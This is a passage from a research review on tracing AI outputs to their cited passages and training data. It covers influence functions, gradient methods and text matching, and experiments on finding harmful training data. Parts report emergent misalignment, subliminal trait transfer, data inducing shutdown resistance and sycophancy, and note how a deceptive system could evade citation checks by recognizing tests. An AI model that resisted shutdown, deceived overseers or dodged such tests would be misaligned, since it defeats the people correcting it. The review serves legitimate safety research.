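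In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) added this control and ran the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. They then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's summary instead, even though the article about Ledger was still in its input.

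On Natural Questions, a set of real user queries, the citation moved for 52 of 371 claims (14.0%). It moved for none without the planted words, as expected, because deleting them restores the original input and the model always gives the same output for the same input. The rates on three other datasets were 14.8%, 9.1% and 2.9%, so no single figure describes the model.

The control mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. Without the planted words, the model cited these passages 100% of the time, because the researchers had chosen them from its existing citations. With the planted words, it cited them somewhere in its new answer 79–90% of the time, which would look alarming without the control.

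These rates are not comparable with those from the substitution test, because Abbas and colleagues tested whether an answer came from memory, while the planting test measures what leads a model to cite a passage. The model may well have learned about Ledger from the article and then cited the cartoon. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that a model told to answer from its passages could be following instructions when it cites the altered one, since that passage does contain the planted words.

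They then tested three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model. The training mainly rewarded final answers that matched a reference answer. None cited more faithfully than the original model. On Natural Questions, their citations moved for 12.8%, 14.1% and 14.7% of claims. R-Search did worse than the original on one dataset, where its rate was 5.9% compared with 2.9%.

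A likely reason is that the reward does not depend on citations, so an agent that finds the right answer but cites the wrong passage loses no reward. The experiment could probably have detected a change of about seven percentage points, so it does not rule out a smaller improvement. The agents also all received the same five passages and could not search, although they had learned to search. All four models have about 7 billion parameters, and larger systems may behave differently.

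### How one model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the process that adds a citation. They asked it factual questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" with either a relevant document or an unrelated one. They then copied internal signals from one run into the other, a technique called *activation patching*. If copying a signal from the run with the relevant document makes the model more likely to cite, that signal contributes to the decision.

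The word "Uganda" in the question provided an important signal. Early in its processing, the model seems to mark the word as one that also appears in the document. Components in the middle of the network carry this information forward, and later ones raise the probability of an opening citation bracket. The model's internal representation of the answer, "Kampala," was not among the most decisive signals. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the process that determines whether the model cites may run alongside the one that produces the answer.

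This fits the planting results, which also suggest that shared words can attract a citation. Van Dort and Heuss also restored more than 90% of missing citations by strengthening the relevant components, which barely affected the answers. But they did not map how the model produces its answers, so they could not show that citing and answering are separate processes. They studied one small model, mostly with a single document, where the choice was whether to cite, not which source to cite.

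### Why a warning is hard to act on

A product could try to detect claims from memory and warn the reader about them. Suppose that 8% of claims come from memory, close to the rate for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Suppose also that a detector flags 70% of these claims (its *sensitivity*) and correctly leaves 80% of the others alone (its *specificity*). The share of flagged claims that really come from memory is

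(0.70 × 0.08) / (0.70 × 0.08 + 0.20 × 0.92) = 0.056 / 0.240 ≈ 23%.

Out of 1,000 claims, the detector would flag 240, of which 56 would be from memory and 184 would be false alarms. It would miss another 24 claims from memory. The flags would still be better than chance, since 240 claims picked at random would include only about 19 from memory. But a reader who found that about three in four warnings were wrong might soon ignore them.

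Abbas and colleagues show that if missing a claim from memory is c times as bad as a false alarm, such a detector is worth using only when the share of correct flags exceeds 1/(1 + c). If the two errors are equally bad, more than half the flags must be correct. If 23% of flags are correct, the detector is worth using only when a miss is more than about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm.

None of their real detectors reached the 50% threshold on any model, and the best result was 45%. The most successful method compared the model's predictions for the disputed value with and without the passages. It ranked a claim from memory as more suspicious than one from the passages 79% of the time on average. ContextCite did so only 51% of the time on the one model where they ran it. Even the better method mainly detects whether a fact was already in the model's memory, and facts in the passages are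 often in its memory too.

### When support is enough

A reader who only wants to know whether a claim has support may not need to know whether the cited passage produced it. If the manager has the study open and it supports the 31%, it doesn't matter to her whether the system read it. A claim can also be false even when the model took it from the passage it cites. The model that dated the iPhone to 1967 was following its passages, and the one that gave the correct date for the Seljuk Empire was ignoring the passages it had been given.

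The cause of a statement matters more when the statement is wrong. Suppose the study reports a 31% fall in the length of hospital stays, and the system writes that admissions fell by 31%. A search for supporting passages would find nothing, but a removal test could lead the manager to the sentence that the system misread. Such leads can help with checking. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that a Llama model was better at judging whether its own answers were correct when it was given only the sources that ContextCite ranked highest than when it was given the full input.

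What caused an answer also matters to an overseer who suspects deception. A deceptive system could reach a conclusion for undisclosed reasons, then cite only genuine passages that support it, and every citation would pass a support check. Changing the passages might expose this, but only if the system does not recognize the test. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model objected to the altered fact in about a quarter of its answers. A model that can spot the alteration could also adjust its answer without mentioning it.

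## How can an output be traced to training data?

If the 31% in the hospital report did not come from a passage in the input, the AI system may have learned it in training. In principle, a removal test works for training data too. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, asked how a model's predictions would change if one example had been left out of its training data. For the hospital report, that example might be a sales brochure containing the 31%. Contributive attribution relies on this comparison.

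A developer can test the brochure's influence directly by deleting it from the training data, training a new model in the same way, and comparing the probability that each model gives the sentence. But each test requires at least one full training run, and runs already cost millions of dollars in 2023. A developer who doesn't suspect a particular document would have to repeat the test for every document in the data. Two runs on identical data can also produce different models, so testing even one document might take several runs to separate its effect from chance.

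Some methods reduce the number of training runs by retraining on random subsets of the data, much as ContextCite deletes random sets of sentences from the input. This still takes many runs, so most methods for language models estimate the data's effect from an already trained model.

### Deriving the influence function

Let θ stand for the model's parameters, N for the number of training examples, and L(z, θ) for the loss on an example z. Training looks for the θ that gives the lowest average loss:

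J(θ) = (1/N) Σ L(zᵢ, θ)

The *gradient* of the loss, written ∇L, lists the rate at which the loss rises as each parameter increases. These rates are called slopes. At the minimum of J, all the slopes of J are zero, since otherwise a small change to the parameters would lower the average loss. The *Hessian*, H, is a table of how each slope of J changes as each parameter changes, so it describes how sharply the average loss curves around the minimum.

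The *influence function* estimates the effect of removing z as follows:

1. Reduce the weight of z by a small amount ε, so that training minimizes J(θ) − εL(z, θ). Setting ε to 1/N removes z completely.
2. At the new minimum the slopes are again zero, so ∇J(θ) = ε∇L(z, θ).
3. If the parameters have moved by a small amount Δθ from the old minimum θ*, the slopes of J have gone from zero to about HΔθ. Treating the slopes for z as unchanged gives HΔθ ≈ ε∇L(z, θ*).
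4. Solving for the move gives Δθ ≈ εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ*).

To get the effect on an output, let f be some measure of it, such as the log probability of the 31% sentence, and multiply the move by the slopes of f:

Δf ≈ (1/N) ∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

A model with one parameter is small enough to check by hand. Suppose the training examples are the numbers 1, 2 and 6, and the loss on a number x is ½(θ − x)². The average loss is lowest at the mean, so θ* = 3. The gradient for the 6 is 3 − 6 = −3. The Hessian is 1, because the slope θ − x rises by 1 whenever θ does. The predicted effect of removing the 6 is therefore

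(1/3) × 1 × (−3) = −1,

which would move the estimate from 3 to 2. But the mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5, so the true change is −1.5.

### What the approximation assumes

The prediction is too small because the formula uses the curvature from before the removal. The 6 accounted for a third of that curvature, so without it the curvature is 2/3, and dividing −1 by 2/3 gives the correct −1.5. For a mean of N numbers, the prediction falls short by 1/N of the true change, so with a million numbers the error would be negligible. The error becomes serious again when the formula is used to predict the effect of deleting a large share of the data.

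The derivation also assumes that there is a single minimum and that training reaches it. Both assumptions hold for the mean and for some simple classifiers. When Koh and Liang applied the formula to one such classifier, trained on handwritten digits, its predictions closely matched the results of retraining. Neither assumption holds for large neural networks. Many different settings of the parameters can fit the data equally well, and developers usually stop training before it reaches a minimum. *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that H may then have no inverse, which leaves the formula undefined. The usual fix is to replace H with a better-behaved approximation and add a small constant, called damping, that makes the result invertible.

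Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, measured where the errors come from in neural networks. The kind of error in the toy example, caused by treating a curved response as a straight line, was comparatively small. Most of the mismatch had other causes: retraining from scratch can end at a different minimum, damping holds the parameters near their current values, and a model that had not finished training changes just because it trains for longer.

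Bae and colleagues concluded that the repaired formula estimates fairly accurately how the finished model would change if someone reduced the weight of one example while penalizing changes to the model's parameters and its predictions on the training data. They call this the *proximal Bregman response function*. The estimate can still help find influential or mislabeled examples, but it does not show how the model would have turned out if it had never been trained on the brochure.

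### Influence functions on language models

For a model with 52 billion parameters, the Hessian would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers, mostly at Anthropic, approximated the Hessian using EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature).

EK-FAC ignores interactions between the model's layers. It approximates the curvature within each layer using two smaller matrices, one for the signals entering the layer and one for the gradients at its output, and corrects the scale using gradients computed from the model. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its part of the exact Hessian would have 16 trillion entries, compared with about 21 million for EK-FAC.

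The method also needs a gradient for every training sequence it considers. Computing these for the whole training set would take about as much computation as training the model, so Grosse and colleagues scanned samples of at least 10 million sequences, or about 5 billion tokens, and reused each gradient for many queries. For some queries they also used a word search to select 10,000 candidates, although this could miss sources that influenced the output without sharing its words.

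One query was a conversation in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential sequences shared only phrases with it, such as "continue existing." For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential sequence was a science-fiction scene in which a computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay. Another influential sequence described a man struggling to survive in a desert.

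Grosse and colleagues found no single decisive source for the outputs they studied. A score of 0.1 means that adding one more copy of a sequence to the training data would raise the probability of the output by about 11%, and scores that high were rare. No sequence scored above 1 in the eight queries they plotted for the 52-billion-parameter model. The scans covered only part of the training data, so they probably missed some stronger sources. Still, a correct attribution for the 31% sentence might be a list of thousands of documents, each with a tiny effect.

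The scores were also surprisingly sensitive to word order. Training sequences had a significant influence only when phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. If the question names the treatment, a document that gives the 31% before naming the treatment might therefore score near zero.

Grosse and colleagues checked EK-FAC against the proximal Bregman response function rather than against retraining. They also analyzed models that had only completed the first stage of training, while many of the responses came from a larger assistant with further training. Their results help explain how a response became possible, but not why the finished assistant gave it instead of another.

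### Comparing gradients

A cheaper approach leaves out the Hessian. A single training step on an example z moves the parameters by −η∇L(z, θ), where η is the learning rate. This changes the loss on a test output by about

−η ∇L(test, θ) · ∇L(z, θ)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive, and training on z makes the output more likely. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced TracIn, which adds up these effects over the course of training. In practice, researchers calculate them at a few *checkpoints*, saved copies of the model from different points in training:

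TracIn(z, test) = Σₜ ηₜ ∇L(z, θₜ) · ∇L(test, θₜ)

*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) notes that the version that follows every step can give two identical documents different scores, because the model trained on them at different times, while the checkpoint version gives them the same score. The checkpoint version is therefore better for estimating a document's typical effect, but worse for reconstructing what happened in one particular run.

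*Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) reports that researchers often use only the last checkpoint to save computation, and that unusual examples with very large gradients can get inflated scores. Suppose the test gradient is (2, 1). A training example with gradient (1, 0.5), which points in the same direction, scores 2.5, but one with gradient (10, −5) scores 15. Dividing each score by the lengths of the two gradients gives the *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for the first example and 0.6 for the second.

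Leaving out the Hessian makes influence estimates less accurate. The Hessian accounts for what Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of the other training examples, which limits how far the parameters can move in each direction. When they left it out in an experiment with handwritten 1s and 7s, every training image with the same label as the test image looked helpful, although many were harmful. In Grosse and colleagues' tests, gradient similarity also matched the proximal Bregman response function less closely than EK-FAC did.

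*TRAK* (2023) uses random projections to compress each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers, then adjusts for patterns that many training examples share. Like the influence function, it relies on a linear approximation. The paper tests the method on image classifiers, an image-text model and two older language models, BERT and mT5.

Another method starts from the output and works back to the training data. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to make its own output more likely and another copy to make it less likely. They then searched for the training examples whose losses differed most between the two copies, which avoids computing a gradient for each example.

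They also ran a retraining test on small models, using four generated sentences. Removing the examples their method had chosen raised the loss on those sentences more than removing examples chosen by three other methods. The sample is small, but few studies of language models do any retraining. In a test on Wikipedia text that needed less compute, they trained the model for one step on the top-ranked example and measured how much the probability of the output changed. In this test, an ordinary word search did better than any other method at choosing a single example.

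### Tracing a trait instead of a sentence

An overseer may care more about a general tendency, such as flattering users, than about one sentence. Tracing a single flattering reply tends to turn up training text with similar wording. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) starts from a feature inside the model instead of the output.

Researchers can often find a direction in a model's internal signals that corresponds to a trait, for example by training a simple classifier on those signals. Concept Influence sets f in the influence formula to the strength of the signal in that direction. The score then estimates how much a training example strengthened the trait, regardless of the example's wording. This method suits broad traits better than a specific claim like the 31%, because researchers are unlikely to have a direction for such a claim.

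The calculation took about 20 minutes for 1,000 training examples, the same as ordinary influence functions. Kowal and colleagues also tested a shortcut that took 57 seconds and often performed about as well at finding harmful training data. It leaves out the gradients and the Hessian, and measures how strongly the model's signals point in the chosen direction as the model processes an example. This is closer to inspecting the training text than to tracing its effect. Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that the shortcut can give a high score to text resembling what the model already writes, even though the model would learn little from it.

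### Matching words

Text matching searches the training data for passages that match an output word for word, but does not estimate their influence on it. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that does this across the entire training data of the OLMo language models. The tool uses an index of the training text and takes about 4.5 seconds for a 450-token answer.

An OLMoTrace match shows where the same words occur in the training data. If the brochure contains the exact 31% sentence, OLMoTrace would find it, but the model might have learned the figure from other pages. The tool would miss a source that gave the figure in different words, and it could not have connected the shutdown conversation with the man in the desert. Its developers describe it as a way to explore where a model *may* have learned a sequence of words.

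Small edits can also hide a source. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), researchers renamed the variables and other identifiers in code snippets. OLMoTrace still did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contained a changed name. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a method that compares sets of short fingerprints instead of unbroken passages.

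Matches may also come from the less important parts of an answer. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to moral judgments by a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. About 86% of the matching tokens were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% were in its explanation and 1% were in the decision. These matches give little evidence about why the model reached one verdict and not another, although the decision's low share is not surprising because it was presumably much shorter than the reasoning.

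### Do the methods agree?

A reviewer might trust a result more if several methods pointed to the same documents. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods from four families: those using gradients, the model's internal signals, separate models that represent a text's meaning as numbers, and shared words. They fine-tuned seven models of up to 8 billion parameters on each of five datasets and had every method score 1,000 training documents.

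Methods from different families mostly disagreed. One test used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same family. Across families, the only combinations above 65% paired a method based on shared words with one based on a separate model of meaning. Two teams using different methods could therefore attribute the 31% sentence to different documents. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports their preferred claim.

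Agreement within a family was weaker than those accuracies suggest. The rankings from simple gradient methods had almost no correlation with those from the method that included the Hessian, even though one kind of method could predict the other's pairwise choices. This is possible because the pairwise test fits a separate weight for each output. That weight can be negative, so a method that ranked the documents in reverse order would still pass perfectly.

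The study did not include retraining, so it cannot show which method was right. Methods that agree may also share an error. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that a document can score highly because of a feature that only occurs alongside the one of interest. A document about road accidents might score highly for the 31% sentence because it also reports a percentage fall. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores for language models only weakly matched what happened when researchers removed or reweighted the data.

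Such mismatches can occur even when the estimate is accurate. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between removing a document, changing its weight slightly and replacing the whole data mixture. An accurate estimate for one of these changes may be a poor guide to the others.

### Attribution in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training examples. It produces several responses to a prompt, a reward function scores them, and training makes the better-scoring responses more likely. An overseer who discovers a bad habit in the model would want to know which responses caused it. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) analyzes errors in methods that follow the training path, but leaves open whether its findings apply to reinforcement learning.

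Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, planted a habit with a known cause in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The made-up word "frobnitz" in a prompt was meant to make the model write "QZXBT." Ten examples introduced this link before reinforcement learning began. During the first 200 of 1,000 training steps, a random half of the responses could earn a bonus reward for containing "QZXBT." The attribution methods had to find the responses that had earned the bonus.

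These responses probably caused much of the habit. In an earlier, closely matched experiment, retraining the model without them weakened the habit in all three runs, while removing the same number of other responses had no effect.

The main experiment also had three runs, which differed only in their *seed*, the number that sets the random choices. The table gives the share of the top-ranked responses that had received the bonus.

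| Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method aimed at the habit | 40.4% | 39.2% | 42.1% |
| Size of the gradient alone | 42.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |
| Chance | 9.4% | 9.4% | 8.6% |

The methods aimed at the habit did more than four times as well as chance, but ranking training steps by the size of their gradients, without any information about the habit, matched or beat the best of them on two of the three seeds. This is because the training algorithm compares responses to the same prompt, and the model learns nothing from a group of responses that all earn the same reward. The bonus created differences in reward, so the steps with a bonus tended to have larger gradients. The rankings found the steps in which the model learned something, but they could not pick out the responses within a step that taught it the habit, because this test gave all the responses in a step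 the same gradient.

Nautiyal then tested individual responses, correcting for fluency. The direction of the gradient distinguished responses with the habit from the others on seeds 1 and 2 but not on seed 0, while its size did so on seeds 0 and 2 but not on seed 1. A single run could therefore have suggested that either measure worked or that it didn't. A new set of responses from the same model could also change the result. On seed 1, the score for direction fell from 0.624 to 0.526, where 0.5 is chance.

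The only consistent signal was the gradient for the QZXBT tokens alone, which pointed toward the habit on all three seeds, so scoring short stretches of text may work better than scoring whole responses. Nautiyal, the paper's only author, tested one small model, one algorithm and one artificial habit, and the effect of gradient size may differ under other algorithms. The experiment is better evidence that attribution studies need these controls than that attribution cannot work in reinforcement learning.

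### Who can use these methods

Most of these methods need the model's *weights* (its learned parameters) as well as its training data, and they take more computation as either one grows.

| Method | What it measures | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions with EK-FAC | Estimated effect, adjusted for curvature | Weights and training data |
| TracIn | Similarity of gradients during training | Saved checkpoints, learning rates and training data |
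| TRAK | Similarity of compressed, adjusted gradients | Weights and training data, ideally with several checkpoints |
| Concept Influence | Estimated effect on an internal feature | Weights, training data and a direction for the feature |
| OLMoTrace | Matching words | The output and an index of the training data |

The hospital manager has none of this for a commercial product. She could ask the developer to run the analysis, but she would have to trust its choice of method and its account of the data. Outside researchers can run it themselves on open models such as OLMo, but the results may not apply to the product she uses.

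Even a developer may lack the necessary records. In reinforcement learning, the training data includes every response the model wrote during training, and these are lost unless someone saves them. Nautiyal's logs contained only hashes of the responses, so the tests on individual responses had to use newly generated ones.

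## Is harmful training data better found by tracing its influence or by reading it?

When a model misbehaves, a developer can search for the cause by ranking the training examples by their attribution scores. The developer can instead inspect the examples directly, using a classifier, another language model or a human auditor to pick out those that look harmful. Researchers have recently compared the two methods by removing the selected examples, retraining the model and measuring what changed.

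Reading works best when the harm is visible in the text, but influence scores can sometimes identify harmful examples that look benign. Both approaches work poorly when the cause of the harm is spread thinly across the whole dataset.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. According to Nature Asia's summary of the study (2026), the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, but it also gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time. For example, when asked for philosophical thoughts, it sometimes answered that AI should enslave humanity. The original model gave no misaligned answers to those questions.

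Betley and colleagues call this *emergent misalignment*. Other researchers have produced it with bad medical advice and other narrow kinds of harmful data. One proposed explanation is that the training strengthens a harmful persona the model learned from earlier text, but the mechanism remains unclear.

### Which bad advice matters most?

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) asked whether all harmful examples contribute equally. They trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, then asked it 44 mostly unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 9 for alignment with human values, and scores below 3 counted as misaligned. About 45% of the answers were misaligned, up from fewer than 5% before the training.

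Paulo and colleagues ranked the examples in two ways. They used EK-FAC to estimate how much each example had contributed to the misaligned answers, and WildGuard, a classifier that reads a prompt and its response, to rate how harmful each example was. For each test, they removed 20% of the examples and retrained the model 12 times with different random choices.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
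|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random 20% | About 45% |
| 20% most influential (EK-FAC) | About 40% |
| 20% least influential (EK-FAC) | Almost 55% |
| 20% most harmful (WildGuard) | No significant change |
| 20% least harmful (WildGuard) | About 47% |

The influence scores contain information that the classifier's ratings lack, but deleting the examples they rank highest is a weak repair. A model trained without the 1,180 most influential examples would still give misaligned answers 40% of the time. The remaining examples were also bad advice, and even the least influential ones produced a misaligned model when Paulo and colleagues trained on them alone.

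Reading a training example gives some clues to its influence. One of the ten most influential examples told a job applicant to explain a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. One of the ten least influential pointed a software engineer with 14 years of experience to a free beginners' course. Influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more obviously wrong. But when a language model rated the examples on these and other qualities, choosing training data by its ratings changed the misalignment rate less than choosing by EK-FAC influence scores.

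EK-FAC had an advantage over WildGuard because Paulo and colleagues calculated its scores from the misaligned model's own answers to the test questions, while WildGuard was given only the training examples. The advantage probably didn't come only from using the test questions themselves, since scores based on half of them worked about as well on the full set.

The scores also depend on the model. For career advice, rankings from two different models were sometimes negatively correlated, while rankings from two runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Scores calculated on the model being retrained generally worked best, so a developer cannot rely on a list of dangerous examples from someone else's model.

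### When good and bad examples are mixed

The first experiment used only bad data, which made it a poor test of how well WildGuard tells bad examples from good ones, so Paulo and colleagues ran a second in which half the advice was good and half was bad. They measured how well each method separated the two using the *AUC*, the probability that a random bad example scores higher than a random good one. WildGuard's AUC was 0.9998, almost perfect, and EK-FAC's was 0.9171.

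Even so, removing the 20% of examples that EK-FAC ranked highest reduced misalignment slightly more than removing WildGuard's top 20%. WildGuard's selection contained more bad advice, but EK-FAC's contained more of the advice that caused misalignment. Neither method could have solved the problem by removing only 20% of the data. If 50 of every 100 examples are bad, a perfect filter that removes 20 of them still leaves 30 bad examples among the remaining 80. When Paulo and colleagues instead trained only on the 20% that either method ranked safest, the model showed no misalignment.

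Reading did better in a similar test. The Alignment Forum post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* mixed harmful data with ordinary conversations and compared several ways of finding the harmful part. A language model that read and scored each example did best, ahead of gradient-based methods such as EK-FAC.

Results differ partly because harmful training data doesn't always resemble the harm it causes. Kowal and colleagues tried to reduce a model's "evil" answers by removing data from several half-harmful datasets. Their fast shortcut, which is closer to reading than to tracing, did well on offensive opinions and on bad medical advice, which resembles the harm it causes. It sometimes failed completely on faulty solutions to math problems, which don't look evil, and gradient-based methods were more reliable there.

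These experiments all used deliberately harmful data. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* studied a fault that arose in the normal training of OLMo 2 7B. The fault came from *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Before DPO, the model refused a request to spread false information about a competitor. Afterward, it complied if the request included a formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words.

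The Goodfire researchers recorded how the model's internal signals differed between complying and refusing. They then ranked the training pairs by whether the chosen and rejected responses differed in the same direction. In the top-ranked pairs, the chosen response complied with an offensive or harmful request and the rejected one refused, so a person could have seen the problem by reading them.

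Removing the 30,000 pairs that Goodfire's method ranked highest, out of 378,000, and retraining cut harmful responses by 63%, more than either a gradient-based method or a language model that read the pairs could achieve. The language model had looked for toxic language, which is only roughly the same as giving in to a harmful request. It also cost about $500 to run, compared with $320 for the gradient-based method and $30 for Goodfire's method after setup. When the researchers removed the smallest number of pairs they tested, the language model and the gradient-based method both reduced harmful responses more than Goodfire's method did.

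### Predicting behavior before training

A practical advantage of reading is that an auditor can do it before anyone trains a model on the data, whereas attribution usually starts with a model that already misbehaves. However, the auditor may not be able to foresee a problem that nobody has observed yet.

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of the difficulty. Anthropic used a dataset about business skills to train Claude Opus 4.7, and after the model's release the data turned out to have increased dishonesty.

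To study such cases, Ye and colleagues searched for small datasets, of about 150 prompts and responses each, that looked ordinary but changed a model's behavior in an unexpected way. They found 6,575 datasets covering eight behaviors, including resisting shutdown and threatening the user. One contained everyday questions with no sign of distress, but a model trained on it apologized repeatedly when criticized.

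Machine-learning researchers then looked at some of the datasets and predicted which of the eight behaviors each dataset would cause. Twenty-one of the researchers passed an attention check. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same prediction task.

| Auditor | Named any behavior the data caused | Named the intended behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% |
| Researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |

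The scoring in the first column is lenient because many datasets caused several behaviors. When GPT-5.6 Sol missed the intended behavior, it usually answered "resisting shutdown," which 67% of the datasets caused. Giving that answer every time, without reading anything, would have scored about 67%, more than the researchers scored. The second column is therefore better evidence that the model could predict behaviors from reading the data. Larger models did not always predict better than smaller ones.

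An auditor should do better on ordinary data than these results suggest, because Ye and colleagues' search favored datasets that language models predicted poorly. Most of the effects were modest, and some disappeared when the researchers trained on the same data again. Still, 72% of the datasets affected all five other models tested, which suggests that the effects come mostly from the data.

An auditor could also examine how a model responds internally to the data. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) averaged a model's internal signals over a dataset and added the average back into the same model while it answered questions, without training it. They tested four datasets with a hidden bias toward an animal, a politician or a place. A keyword search and a reading by GPT-4o detected none of the biases.

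The new method predicted that a model's preference for pandas would rise from 13.4% to 25.8%, and training raised it to 30.0%. It was much less accurate for Ronald Reagan, predicting 22.0% when the true figure was 98.4%. For New York City it predicted a rise from 75.8% to 83.0%, but training cut the figure to 3.4%. Wang and colleagues also tried several strengths for the added signal and reported the best result, but a developer could not tell which strength was best without a trained model to compare against.

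### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Harmful training data is hardest to find by reading when it has no visible connection to the behavior it causes. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025, published in *Nature* in 2026), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student," a copy of the same original model, on the numbers. The student's rate of choosing owls as its favorite animal rose by 48 percentage points. Misalignment passed through number sequences in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

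They call this *subliminal learning*. A mathematical result in the study helps explain it. If a student starts from the same parameters as its teacher, a small enough training step on anything the teacher writes moves the student's parameters toward the teacher's. The student therefore picks up some of the teacher's distinctive traits, whatever the text is about. This also explains why the effect has mainly appeared when teacher and student come from the same model.

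Ordinary sentences can also pass a trait from one model to another. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) used a teacher model with a preference for dolphins to paraphrase sentences on unrelated subjects. A second model rejected any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Student models trained on the remaining paraphrases chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than those trained on paraphrases from a neutral teacher.

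The effect was almost as large, at 18.1 points, when every sentence insulted dolphins, for example by calling them vicious bullies. A reader looking for praise of dolphins would have found the opposite of what the student learned. But the effect was strong for only two of the five animals. Gisler and colleagues tested a single small model, GPT-4.1 nano, and did not have people check the paraphrases.

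In principle, attribution should do better here because it does not depend on what the text means. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tested this on number sequences, with three models and three animals per model. The researchers ranked the data by its estimated effect on the student's choice of animal, then trained new students on different parts of the ranking.

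EK-FAC worked well for Qwen2.5-3B when the teacher had a preference for dogs. Training on the top 30% of the sequences produced the full effect, and students trained only on the bottom part chose dogs less often than the original model. The ranking was much less useful for the same model when the preference was for elephants. For OLMo 3 7B, dogs were the only animal for which any method could separate influential sequences from the rest. Weckbecker and colleagues could not explain why the method worked in some cases and failed in others.

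EK-FAC was more consistent when it scored individual tokens and the model was kept from learning from the highest-scoring ones. This is probably because the signal is in a few numbers scattered across many sequences, so averaging the scores over a whole sequence hides it.

A method based on *divergence tokens* usually did even better. Teachers with different favorite animals write nearly identical sequences, and these tokens, the few places where the sequences differ, account for most of the effect. But a developer can only find them by training comparison teachers with other traits, which requires some idea of which traits to compare.

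Attribution has the same weakness, because Weckbecker and colleagues had to know that they were looking for a love of dogs. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, avoid this requirement. They train copies of a model on several different tasks, all written by the same teacher, and look for a parameter change that is nearly the same every time, because a hidden trait should stay constant while skills vary from task to task. Exaggerating the shared change made the model mention its favorite animal in answers about other things, which revealed the trait. The method identifies a trait in the model but doesn't locate the examples responsible, and it always returns some parameter change, even if there is no trait to find.

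### When there is no small set to remove

Filtering assumes that a limited number of examples cause the problem. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where this assumption fails. It studies *sycophantic agreement*, in which a model gives a correct answer and then abandons it because the user objects. The rate of sycophantic agreement in OLMo 3 7B rose from 12% to 32% during DPO.

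Reading the roughly 260,000 training pairs revealed no explanation. Only 11 contained a user correcting a fact, and in none of those did the model give up a correct answer. A language model rated 5.9% of the chosen responses and 6.4% of the rejected ones as agreeing with the user's view. When only one response in a pair endorsed a user's false belief, that response was the chosen one 10.6% of the time. Someone reading the pairs would conclude that they trained the model to resist false claims.

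Blank and colleagues also tried tracing, using the Goodfire method that had cut harmful responses by 63% in OLMo 2. Removing the 60,000 highest-ranked pairs did not reduce the sycophancy either.

The cause was a difference between the two models that had written much of the data. In about half of the pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every chosen response and a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected response. The large model was also 22.5 times as likely to give in to a user's objection. DPO in effect rewards a response y according to

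ln(p_C(y) / p_R(y)),

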